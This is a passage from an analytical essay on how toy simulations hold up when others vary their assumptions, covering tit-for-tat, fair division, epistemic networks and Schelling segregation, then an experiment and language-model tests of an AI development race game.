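Suppose that before the test, a modeller gave the favoured explanation a probability of 50 percent, the copying rule 30 percent, and some other assumption shared by both versions 20 percent. Ruling out the copying rule raises the probability of the favoured explanation to 0.5/0.7, or 71 percent. If the conditions for applying that explanation to real companies still have a 30 percent chance of holding, the probability of the claim about real companies rises from 15 to 21 percent.

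The remaining 29 percent belongs to assumptions that the new version did not change. One is that when a disaster happens, a developer loses only what it has earned. The earlier calculation already tests this assumption by making both developers lose nine times the prize in a disaster. With those losses, developers become safe at a 50 percent risk and the result disappears.

This time the rival was right, so the modeller has to narrow the model claim. At a 50 percent risk, haste spreads if developers lose little in a disaster beyond their own earnings. The world claim then also requires that AI companies expect to bear only a small part of a disaster's losses. If the earlier 30 percent didn't allow for this condition, and the modeller thinks there is an even chance that it holds, the 30 percent falls to 15. The next useful evidence would come from the companies' insurance, legal liability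 and how they make decisions.

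## How earlier toy simulations fared when others varied them

Most simulations of AI risk are too new for other researchers to have tested them much. Four older toy models, about cooperation, fairness, scientific communication and housing, have had far more attention. Their histories show which changes of assumption undermined the models' results, and who thought of making those changes.

### Tit-for-tat

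In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod published the results of two computer tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got 0. The first tournament had 14 entries and the second had 62. Tit-for-tat, a program that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, won both.

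Tit-for-tat's second win was impressive because the entrants knew how the first tournament had ended and could design programs to do better. Axelrod also recalculated the second tournament with six different weightings of the entries, and tit-for-tat won five and came second in the other. But these recalculations all used the same programs, and a program's success depends heavily on which others are playing. Axelrod noticed that a more forgiving program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. When someone entered it in the second tournament, it came 24th.

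In a 1998 review of Axelrod's work, the economist Ken Binmore objected that other starting populations favour other strategies. A small calculation shows how much the population matters. Suppose games last 200 rounds and 20 percent of players always defect, 60 percent always cooperate and 20 percent play tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player then averages 520 points per game and a defector 681. Swapping the shares of tit-for-tat players and those who always cooperate leaves the tit-for-tat average at 520 but lowers the defector's to 362.

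Tit-for-tat players also score less against each other when they make mistakes. Two who never make mistakes get 3 points each per round. If they occasionally make the wrong move, one mistake starts a run of alternating retaliation, and the next may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. In a long game, both cooperate in a quarter of the rounds, both defect in another quarter, and they alternate in the remaining half. Each therefore averages 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.25 points per round, however rare the mistakes are. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reported in 1993 that a different strategy, which repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one, outperforms tit-for-tat when players make mistakes.

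In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson found a kind of strategy that had escaped notice through three decades of work on the game. A player can choose four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the last round, so that in the long run its score above 1 is, say, three times the other player's score above 1, whatever the other player does. Against someone who always cooperates, one such strategy averages 3.73 points a round and leaves the other player 1.91. Tit-for-tat can't be exploited in this way because it keeps the two scores equal over a long game. But the only equal scores that fit the three-to-one rule are 1 each, so the two players end up defecting. (Two extortionists also get 1 each, which is one reason such strategies struggle in an evolving population.)

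The general claim that reciprocity can sustain cooperation among players who meet repeatedly survived, but the claim that tit-for-tat is the best way to play did not. It failed when others changed the simulation's structure by using a different population, letting players make mistakes, or adding a new type of opponent. Axelrod's computers could have handled all of these changes, but nobody had yet thought of Press and Dyson's strategies.

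None of this work tests whether people face Prisoner's Dilemmas. Axelrod argued that soldiers did in the trenches of the First World War, where each side often avoided shooting to kill unless the other had caused casualties. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998) doubt that they did in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, because a soldier at the front had no obvious incentive to shoot first.

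### Fair division

D'Arms and colleagues mainly targeted a model of how fairness might evolve, from Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* (first published in 1996). Two players each demand a share of a cake. If the demands total no more than the whole cake, both get what they asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything. In the simplest version, players demand a third, a half or two-thirds, and strategies that earn more than average become more common.

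This population can settle in two stable states. In one, everyone demands half. In the other, half the players are modest and demand a third, and half are greedy and demand two-thirds. Everyone in the second state averages a third of a cake, since the greedy players get two-thirds only half the time. A newcomer who demands half succeeds only against the modest players and averages a quarter, so demanding half can't spread. The unequal state is also common. In Alexander and Skyrms (1999), *Bargaining with Neighbors*, players divided ten dimes, and 62,209 of 100,000 random starting populations ended in equal division. Nearly all the others ended in some unequal mixture.

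Skyrms then had players meet their own type in a fifth of encounters and meet at random in the rest. The greedy players now waste more encounters on each other, so the unequal mixture shifts to five-eighths modest and three-eighths greedy. A fair newcomer averages 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 5/8) = 0.35, which beats the 0.33 that everyone else gets. Fairness therefore spreads from any starting population that includes all three types. By the same algebra, the unequal mixture becomes unstable once the share of these own-type encounters exceeds one-sixth, so Skyrms's value of one-fifth is not far above the minimum.

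D'Arms and colleagues asked why greedy players would seek each other out when they get nothing from meeting. If only the fair players do so, the unequal mixture returns to half and half, and a fair newcomer averages about 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.30, which is too little to spread. In their simulations, the unequal outcome reappeared. When they also let greedy players avoid each other with the same strength, the set of starting populations that ended unequally grew by about 67 percent. It grew by about another 13 percent when being choosy reduced a player's payoff.

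Skyrms replied with proofs in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*. The model in which players tend to meet their own type is structurally stable, meaning that sufficiently small changes to its equations leave the pattern of outcomes the same. Even without that tendency, any population in which more than 70 percent demand half moves to equal division. In such a population, fair players average at least 0.35, modest ones get 0.33 and greedy ones get at most 0.20, so any process that favours the best-performing strategy will lead to equal division.

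But the proofs cover only small changes to the meeting rule, and D'Arms and colleagues had made a large one. Skyrms agreed that such changes can make a qualitative difference and that the explanation needs independent evidence about who met whom. He still suspected that the unequal mixture would become unstable again if fair players more strongly sought each other and greedy players more strongly avoided each other. D'Arms and colleagues had reported the opposite, and a rough calculation with their formulas supports them. If the two tendencies are equally strong, a fair newcomer to the unequal mixture averages a quarter of a cake at any strength up to one-half.

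Alexander and Skyrms offered a better reason why players would tend to meet others who use the same strategy. They put 10,000 players on a grid, where each one bargained with its eight neighbours over ten dimes and then copied the most successful. Equal division took over in more than 99.5 percent of runs, in about 16 generations on average. A player inside a patch of players who demand five gets 40 dimes, and one on the patch's straight edge gets 35 when facing a mixture of players who demand four and six. A player just outside the edge who demands six can collect from at most five neighbours, which yields 30 dimes. Players there therefore copy the demand for five, and the patch expands.

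This model changed both the meeting rule and the copying rule, so Alexander and Skyrms ran all four combinations. The table shows how many of 10,000 runs ended in equal division.

| | Copy the most successful neighbour | Copy any more successful neighbour, with better odds for higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed neighbours | 9,972 | 9,973 |
| New random neighbours each generation | 6,833 | 6,964 |

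The neighbours made nearly all the difference. This test was a full factorial, which Eicher's claim of synergy lacked, and it shows that a model's author can test the model well. *Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice* (2000), a further reply to D'Arms and colleagues, also relied on a spatial model.

Later authors divided the population into groups. O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, reviews models in which players can see which of two groups a partner belongs to and adjust their demands. If everyone in one group demands 7 of 10 units from the other group, and the other group always demands 3, no encounter between the groups wastes anything. In a single population, equal division has the advantage of avoiding the waste of mismatched demands. It loses that advantage between groups, because players can use the group labels to determine who should demand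 more. O'Connor reports that some of these models still reach fairness most often, but many reach unequal norms with high probability.

The narrower lesson is that equal division is stable in every version of the basic game that Skyrms examined, but it is nearly certain to emerge only if players tend to meet others who use the same strategy and don't treat groups differently. Each variation changed a structural assumption about who meets whom or what players can see. Skyrms ran the first of these variations in 1996 and could have run the others then too.

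### Scientists who share less

In Kevin Zollman's 2007 model, a scientific community can be more reliable when its members know less about each other's results. In a medical version, doctors choose between an old drug that works half the time and a new one that is slightly better. They start with random opinions, use the drug they prefer, and learn from their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to. If they all come to prefer the old drug, nobody tests the new one again. When all the doctors share their results with each other, one unlucky batch can cause this. In a sparse network, such as a ring in which each doctor hears from two others, some doctors don't see those results and keep testing the new drug.

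Zollman gave the new drug a success rate of 0.501 against 0.5 for the old one. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model at least 10,000 times per setting, with success rates for the new drug of up to 0.7, communities of 4 to 100 doctors, and 1 to 6,000 patients per doctor in each round. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each, the ring's advantage was less than 2 percentage points at a success rate of 0.51 and disappeared at 0.525 and above.

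This happens because misleading results become rare as the new drug's success rate rises. Suppose five doctors each try the drug on 1,000 patients and pool their results. At a success rate of 0.501, there is a 44 percent chance that fewer than half the patients recover, which makes the better drug look worse. At 0.525, the chance is about one in 5,000.

Larger communities also gained little from sharing less. With 100 doctors and a success rate of 0.501, the ring found the better drug in every run and the fully connected network in 99.12 percent of them. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected network. Smaller batches increased the ring's advantage. Sharing less therefore helps where learning is hard, because the treatments are similar, the community is small or the batches are small.

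Zollman had looked at this kind of variation and reported in a footnote to the 2007 paper that at any setting of the parameters "the relationship between the three networks remains the same". (The third network was a wheel, a ring with a hub.) Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the order reverse, so the footnote may be correct about the direction of the effect. But readers could not tell from it that the effect was too small to detect over most of the wider range. Zollman could have run this parameter sweep, though perhaps with fewer runs or smaller networks.

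It is less clear how far the result should change advice to scientists. A preprint of the same paper, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner's *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* (2016), called reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation". The published version says only that confidence in the effect should fall to some degree, since nobody knows which settings match real communities. It also mentions another model and two experiments with people that found a similar effect. For cases where the effect occurs, the published version suggests remedies that don't withhold data, such as requiring more evidence before anyone abandons a theory.

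Other critics changed Zollman's idealisations rather than the numbers. *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2018) simulates scientists exploring rival theories made up of arguments. When they discover an objection to an argument, they look for a reply instead of simply lowering their confidence. Groups of 10 to 100 scientists shared findings outside their own teams with a probability of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 1. Groups that shared nothing outside their teams did worst. More sharing made groups faster or left their speed about the same, with similar success.

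This result counts against a general rule that scientists should share less, but it doesn't show which of Zollman's assumptions was responsible, because Borg and colleagues changed the evidence, the way scientists respond to it and the definition of success all at once. In their model a run succeeds if no theory has more supporters than the best one, whereas Zollman required everyone to settle on the better option, so a community that stays divided could count as a success in their model but not in his. Frey and Šešelja, two members of the same team, later altered several idealisations within Zollman's own framework and concluded that the effect of connections depends strongly on context, which agrees with the narrower lesson from the parameter sweep.

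### Segregation without strong prejudice

Thomas Schelling's model, published in full in 1971, has the best record of the four. Two groups of people live on a board with some empty squares, and anyone with too few neighbours from their own group moves. Schelling found that mild preferences could produce much more segregation than anyone wanted. In a version that comes with the modelling program NetLogo, people who want at least 30 percent of their neighbours to be like them end up with about 70 percent on average.

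A person with eight neighbours needs at least three from their own group to reach 30 percent. If two equal groups are mixed at random, only about 14 percent of people have fewer. But when one of these people moves, neighbours from the same group lose a similar neighbour, and some become dissatisfied too. The newcomer can also make people from the other group dissatisfied at the new address, so a few moves can set off many more.

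Later authors changed the size and shape of neighbourhoods, the rules for moving and the preferences themselves, and segregation usually persisted. In 2007, Romans Pancs and Nicolaas Vriend found that it could develop even when agents liked an evenly mixed neighbourhood best. Elizabeth Bruch and Robert Mare had reported in 2006 that segregation largely disappeared if preferences changed smoothly instead of at a threshold. Arnout van de Rijt, David Siegel and Michael Macy replied in 2009 that Bruch and Mare's simulation contained an error, and that smooth preferences could also produce segregation.

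Some changes do remove the segregation. If people judge their neighbourhood by the nearest 80 residents instead of the nearest eight, and still want 30 percent to be like them, hardly anyone in a random mixture would move. Only about one person in 10,000 would have fewer than 24 similar neighbours, so the board would stay mixed. The model therefore produces segregation only if people have stronger preferences or a fairly local view.

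Schelling had already varied the preferences and the sizes of the groups. Istrate notes that Schelling could devise the model with only pen and paper, but counting 80 neighbours for every person on a large board would have been hopeless by hand. Researchers still accept the main lesson, that mild preferences can produce segregation. They can't use the model alone to say how much of a city's segregation comes from preferences, because it leaves out discrimination by landlords and lenders.

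### Who chooses the variation

These four cases don't give a failure rate for toy simulations. They are famous partly because people argued about them, while most published simulations are never rebuilt by anyone else. Those obscure models might be less robust than these four, or more.

The cases suggest why authors can miss the important change when they check their own simulations. Authors usually vary the assumptions they regard as auxiliary. Axelrod reweighted the entries he had, and Zollman checked the order of the networks but didn't report where the gap between them closed. Critics start from an assumption they think may be producing the result. D'Arms and colleagues picked the meeting rule because the case for fairness depended on it. Critics need not be hostile. Rosenstock and colleagues, for example, thank Zollman for comments on their paper.

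Passing a check should raise confidence in a result more when the check was more likely to expose a fragile one. Suppose a modeller thinks a result is equally likely to be sound or fragile, and that a sound result will pass any reasonable check. If an author's routine check would expose a fragile result only 10 percent of the time, passing it raises the probability that the result is sound from 50 to 53 percent. If a critic's check would expose a fragile result half the time, passing it raises the probability to 67 percent. These rates are invented, but the reasoning follows Schupbach's argument that a check helps by ruling out a plausible rival explanation.

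Authors can do some of this testing themselves. Istrate recommends trying to break a result, identifying which feature of the model made it fail, and then restating the result so that it holds more widely. He developed this approach for the order in which agents act, and proposes extending it to networks and starting conditions, the kinds of change that mattered most for Skyrms. The change that breaks a result still has to be plausible, since almost any result can be broken by an absurd assumption.

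Modellers find it hard to doubt assumptions that seemed natural when they built the model. Before running their checks, they could ask someone who disbelieves the result to name the assumption most likely to be responsible and a realistic replacement for it. For the evolutionary models of AI races, a sceptic would probably choose the small loss that a disaster causes rather than the selection strength. In the earlier checks, the results held when the selection strength changed but not when the loss was raised.

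## Testing AI race models on people and language models

A modeller who replaces the assumption a sceptic distrusts still decides how every developer behaves. Developers in the race models copy successful developers or calculate their best response because the modeller wrote that rule, and no change to the equations can show whether people would do the same. Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, argues that a model can surprise its builder, but that the builder can always trace the surprise to something in the model. An experiment can also "confound" the experimenter with behaviour that existing theory doesn't explain, provided participants are free to do something unexpected.

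Fernández Domingos and Han ran such an experiment on a simplified AI race. Their predicted result did not appear, so they changed their model.

### A race for two pounds

Pairs of people played online, each in the role of a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half. Two safe players earned 1 unit each for the round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine rounds. The player with more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

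A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40 percent chance of a setback. A loser kept the round payments and faced no risk of a setback, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

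The table shows the units a player can expect to earn if both players stick to one choice throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

If players used only these two strategies and copied whoever earned more, copying would favour Unsafe below a maximum risk of about 66 percent and Safe above it. In the short race of Han and colleagues, the threshold is 78 percent. Both thresholds lie between 60 and 90 percent, so by this reasoning the groups at those two risk levels should behave very differently.

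### The comparison planned in advance

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the comparison between 60 and 90 percent, publicly committing to their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, explains that this practice spread because researchers can analyse most data in many reasonable ways and may, without any dishonesty, report the analysis that gave the result they hoped for. When a large project repeated published studies, 97 percent of the originals had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36 percent of the repeats did.

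The main hypothesis was that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60. After the first round, people chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time at 60 percent and 56.4 percent at 90. The spread of individual results makes a true drop of more than about 5 points unlikely, or perhaps 7 points if partners influenced each other. The models imply a far larger drop. A parameter sweep could not have exposed this mismatch, because the models would have produced their abrupt switch every time.

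The experimenters had also expected people's attitudes to risk to matter. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. The choice of gamble did not predict who would play Unsafe.

In the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, people chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time, which differs significantly from each of the other groups in a simple test. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing the first results, and they recruited the three groups at different times instead of assigning people at random. South Africans made up 69 percent of the low-risk group, 23 percent of the middle group and 43 percent of the high-risk group. In a regression that controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences shrink and are no longer significant. The experiment is therefore weak evidence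 that risk affects people's choices, though it would be surprising if risk had no effect at all.

### Opponents and race position

Fernández Domingos and Han then searched 2,888 decisions by 338 people for patterns they had not planned to test. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. If a player's own last choice was Safe, their odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high when the opponent had chosen Unsafe, comparable to the difference between a 50 percent chance and a 65 percent chance. The association was stronger if the player's last choice was also Unsafe.

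The size of this pattern depends on the statistical model. The preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.3, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). The estimate may fall because some pairs were more reckless than others throughout, so the opponent's last move was partly a sign of how reckless the pair was. The player's own last move hardly matters in the main regression but is the strongest predictor in the preregistered one, in which people tended to switch back to Safe after choosing Unsafe.

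The finding in the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, is less certain. In the fullest regression, a player who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had just chosen Safe (p = 0.048). But adding up the coefficients shows that if the player had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead went with more unsafe play, whatever the opponent had done. In a simpler regression that ignores how the last moves affect this relationship, the coefficient also has the opposite sign to the one the title implies.

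The title could still be right. Unsafe choices move a player forward, so reckless people tend to be in front, and this could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind. An experimenter could test this by giving a random player in each pair a head start. A computer opponent that moves at random would show whether one Unsafe move provokes another. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their regressions don't isolate cause and effect. They also kept the competition constant, with one rival and the same prize in every group, so they never tested the reduction in competitive pressure that they recommend.

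### A model fitted to the results

Many participants chose Unsafe in the first round and then responded to their opponent, a pattern missing from the earlier models. In the model of Han and colleagues, only reciprocators respond to a rival, and they start safe. Fernández Domingos and Han kept the three earlier strategies and added a fourth, which starts unsafe and then copies the opponent's last move.

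This strategy does well against players who are always safe. In a nine-round race, it chooses Unsafe once and wins by half a step. Even at a maximum risk of 90 percent, its chance of a setback is 10 percent, so its expected payoff is about 99 units, compared with 59 for a safe player facing another safe player. With the fourth strategy available, a population of always-safe players is not stable at any of the three risk levels. A modeller could have discovered this without an experiment, but here the participants' choices revealed the missing strategy.

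The new model is still evolutionary. A player compares their earnings with another player's and adopts the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in earnings)),

where β is the selection strength. At the reference value of 2, a player almost always copies someone who earns 50 units more. With β at 0.01, the value that best fits the experiment, the chance is only 62 percent. It would be 50 percent if earnings had no influence. The best fit also uses a higher mutation rate, so that players switch strategy at random 5 percent of the time instead of 2.

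*Humans Are More Diverse* reports that, at the reference settings, the model predicts 99.2, 98.0 and 1.9 percent Unsafe play at the three risk levels. These predictions miss the experimental averages by 35 to 55 percentage points. Guessing 50 percent every time would have missed by about 14, 6 and 6 points.

If the four strategies are equally common and meet at random, exactly half of all choices are Unsafe, whatever the risk, because swapping Safe and Unsafe turns the always-safe strategy into the always-unsafe one and each copying strategy into the other. Weakening selection and adding mutation pull the model towards this even mixture, and people's choices were also fairly close to half and half. The fit shows that these strategies, with enough noise, can produce roughly the observed rates, but it gives little reason to prefer them to other explanations, such as people choosing almost at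 random with a slight tendency to imitate their opponent.

The fit also doesn't support the claim about falling behind, because none of the four strategies takes account of race position. Nor does it support the assumption that players copy those who are more successful, because each participant played only one race and could not adopt the strategy of someone who had earned more. The experiment therefore gives this part of the model no low-level confirmation, and the value 0.01 does not measure how strongly people copy success.

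Fitting a model to known results is sometimes legitimate. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that if fitted data counted for nothing, a successful theory would lose all its support whenever someone revised it to cover a new observation. Fitted data also have one advantage, since nobody could have manipulated them to suit a hypothesis that didn't exist yet. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that the problem is methods that don't guard against overfitting, which means matching chance features of one set of data. That danger is obvious here, because the model has two adjustable numbers, a list of strategies chosen after seeing the data, and only three average rates to match.

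The model's closest thing to a real prediction concerns the low-risk group. The revised model led Fernández Domingos and Han to expect clearer differences at lower risk, and the new group did choose Unsafe more often. But most theories would predict more risk-taking when risks are lower. The expectation also depended on which settings they used, because the model's reference settings put almost all of the change between 60 and 90 percent risk, not between 10 and 60. They then included the new group's results when fitting the model.

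A stronger test would be to keep the fitted settings fixed and predict in advance how often people will choose Unsafe in a new version of the race, perhaps one with a maximum risk of 30 percent or a larger prize. Suppose the model gave a 90 percent chance that the rate would fall within a particular 5-point range between 40 and 80 percent, while a rival explanation treated all rates between 40 and 80 percent as equally likely. The rival would give that range a one in eight chance, so a result within it would favour the model by about 7 to 1. The existing fit can't provide this kind of support, because a rival with its own adjustable numbers could probably match the three averages just as well.

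### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, which Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote, tested seven language models on the same two-player race. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. People averaged 56 percent, and the three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

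The table compares five of these language models with people and with the evolutionary model. Each figure for a language model comes from ten races, and the figures for people exclude the first round. All figures are rounded to whole numbers.

| Percentage of choices that were Unsafe | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model, reference settings | 99 | 98 | 2 |
| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
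| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |

The Gemini models became more cautious as the risk rose, which is the direction the theory predicts, but all three still chose Unsafe more than half the time at 90 percent risk. GPT-5-nano was mostly safe at every risk level. Claude Opus 5 switched sharply, from almost always choosing Unsafe at low risk to almost never choosing it at high risk. It chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time overall, which implies that it was mostly safe at 60 percent risk too, so it switched at a lower risk than the evolutionary model does. The paper doesn't treat these mismatches as a failed test, because language models responding to a prompt are not an evolving population. The same reasoning could apply to people who play a single race.

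The strategies varied more among people than within any one language model. A clustering program sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns, all of which appeared among the human participants. Three of these patterns covered 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games, and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's. This is not very surprising, because 60 games by one language model are more like one person playing 60 times than like 60 different people. Across all seven language models, the strategies varied widely.

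The rules guarantee that winners play Unsafe more often than losers, because both players complete the same number of rounds and only Unsafe choices bring extra steps. People and language models therefore had to agree on the direction of this gap, which was 16 percentage points for people and about 20 for the language models.

It is also unclear how well the seven language models understood the game. The paper tested understanding only in a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, which correctly answered 97.4 percent of questions about the rules but only 22.2 percent of those that asked it to update the state of the race after a move, and 16.7 percent of those about expected earnings. The seven models may have understood the game much better, but without the same test nobody can tell whether their cautious choices reflected caution or a misunderstanding of the game.

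The wording of the prompt had large effects on the language models. When the prompt described a company's executive as having one of six attitudes to risk, moving from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 points, depending on the language model. Among people, measured attitude to risk had almost no relationship with unsafe play. These results don't conflict, because an instruction to be bold differs from a bold temperament. But the experimenter's choice of instruction largely determines the result.

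Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of a test for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, depending on the language model, the prompt and the treatment of outliers. A researcher could pick three language models that agreed and report a consistent finding, which Vaccaro calls an "illusion of robustness". Preregistration would help here even more than with human participants, because another run costs a few pennies and readers of the published paper can't tell that it happened. *Humans Are More Diverse* describes its own findings as exploratory.

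### From players to developers

Fernández Domingos and Han argue that a simplified race is useful because it isolates the incentives of competitors from everything else that affects them. Morgan's more general reason to take such experiments seriously is that the participants are real people making decisions for real money, whereas the developers in a model are equations, so the experiments give a stronger basis for inferences about the economy. The tendency to answer an opponent's move in kind also matches many earlier experiments on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which makes the pattern more credible but also suggests that it is not specific to AI.

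Morgan also warns of "over-tamed behaviour", where a laboratory restricts people so much that they stop acting as they would outside it. The stakes in this race were tiny. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who were always unsafe could expect about 14 pence each, compared with £1.18 if both were always safe. People may gamble with a pound for fun. A company with billions at stake might be more careful, or it might feel that it has to win, and the experiment can't show which.

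Each player was also one anonymous person deciding in two minutes. In a company, engineers, executives, lawyers and investors may disagree about a release, and regulators or customers may punish a careless one. Companies can also talk to each other and sign agreements, which the players could not. Most companies have several rivals, and adding rivals enlarged the dilemma zone in the model of Han and colleagues. *Humans Are More Diverse* tested two language models in groups of three, four and five and found no steady increase in Unsafe choices as the groups grew. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16.2, 26.8 and 21.9 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83 and 87 percent. But the round payments and the prompt length changed along with the group size, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of group size either.

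The rule about setbacks may matter most. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and it harmed no one else. A real company can have an accident while it is behind, and the accident can harm its rivals and the public. We can't learn from the experiment whether people would take fewer risks if a setback could hurt others, or more risks if others would bear most of the loss.

Another difference is that each player saw every choice the opponent made, while an AI company often can't tell how much safety testing a rival has skipped. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest transparency as one way to reduce the pressure to match unsafe behaviour. But more than half of the choices in their experiment were Unsafe, even though the players already had complete transparency about each other's choices. Transparency might still help companies check whether a rival is keeping a promise, but the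 experiment didn't test this because it included no promises.

Vaccaro notes that AI agents increasingly negotiate and make decisions for people and organisations, so language models' behaviour is worth studying for its own sake and not only as a substitute for human behaviour. If a company let an AI agent decide when to release a product, that agent's choices in a race would be directly relevant. The test would have to use the same model, instructions and information as the company does, because results for one prompt are weak evidence of how the model would behave with another.

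Experimenters could close some of these gaps with modest effort. They could let teams discuss each decision, hide the opponent's choices, allow players to make agreements, or make a setback hurt both sides. If people still matched unsafe moves after several such changes, it would be more plausible that companies do too. Hiding the choices would be especially useful because players couldn't respond to their rival's actual moves and would have to guess them, as AI companies often do.
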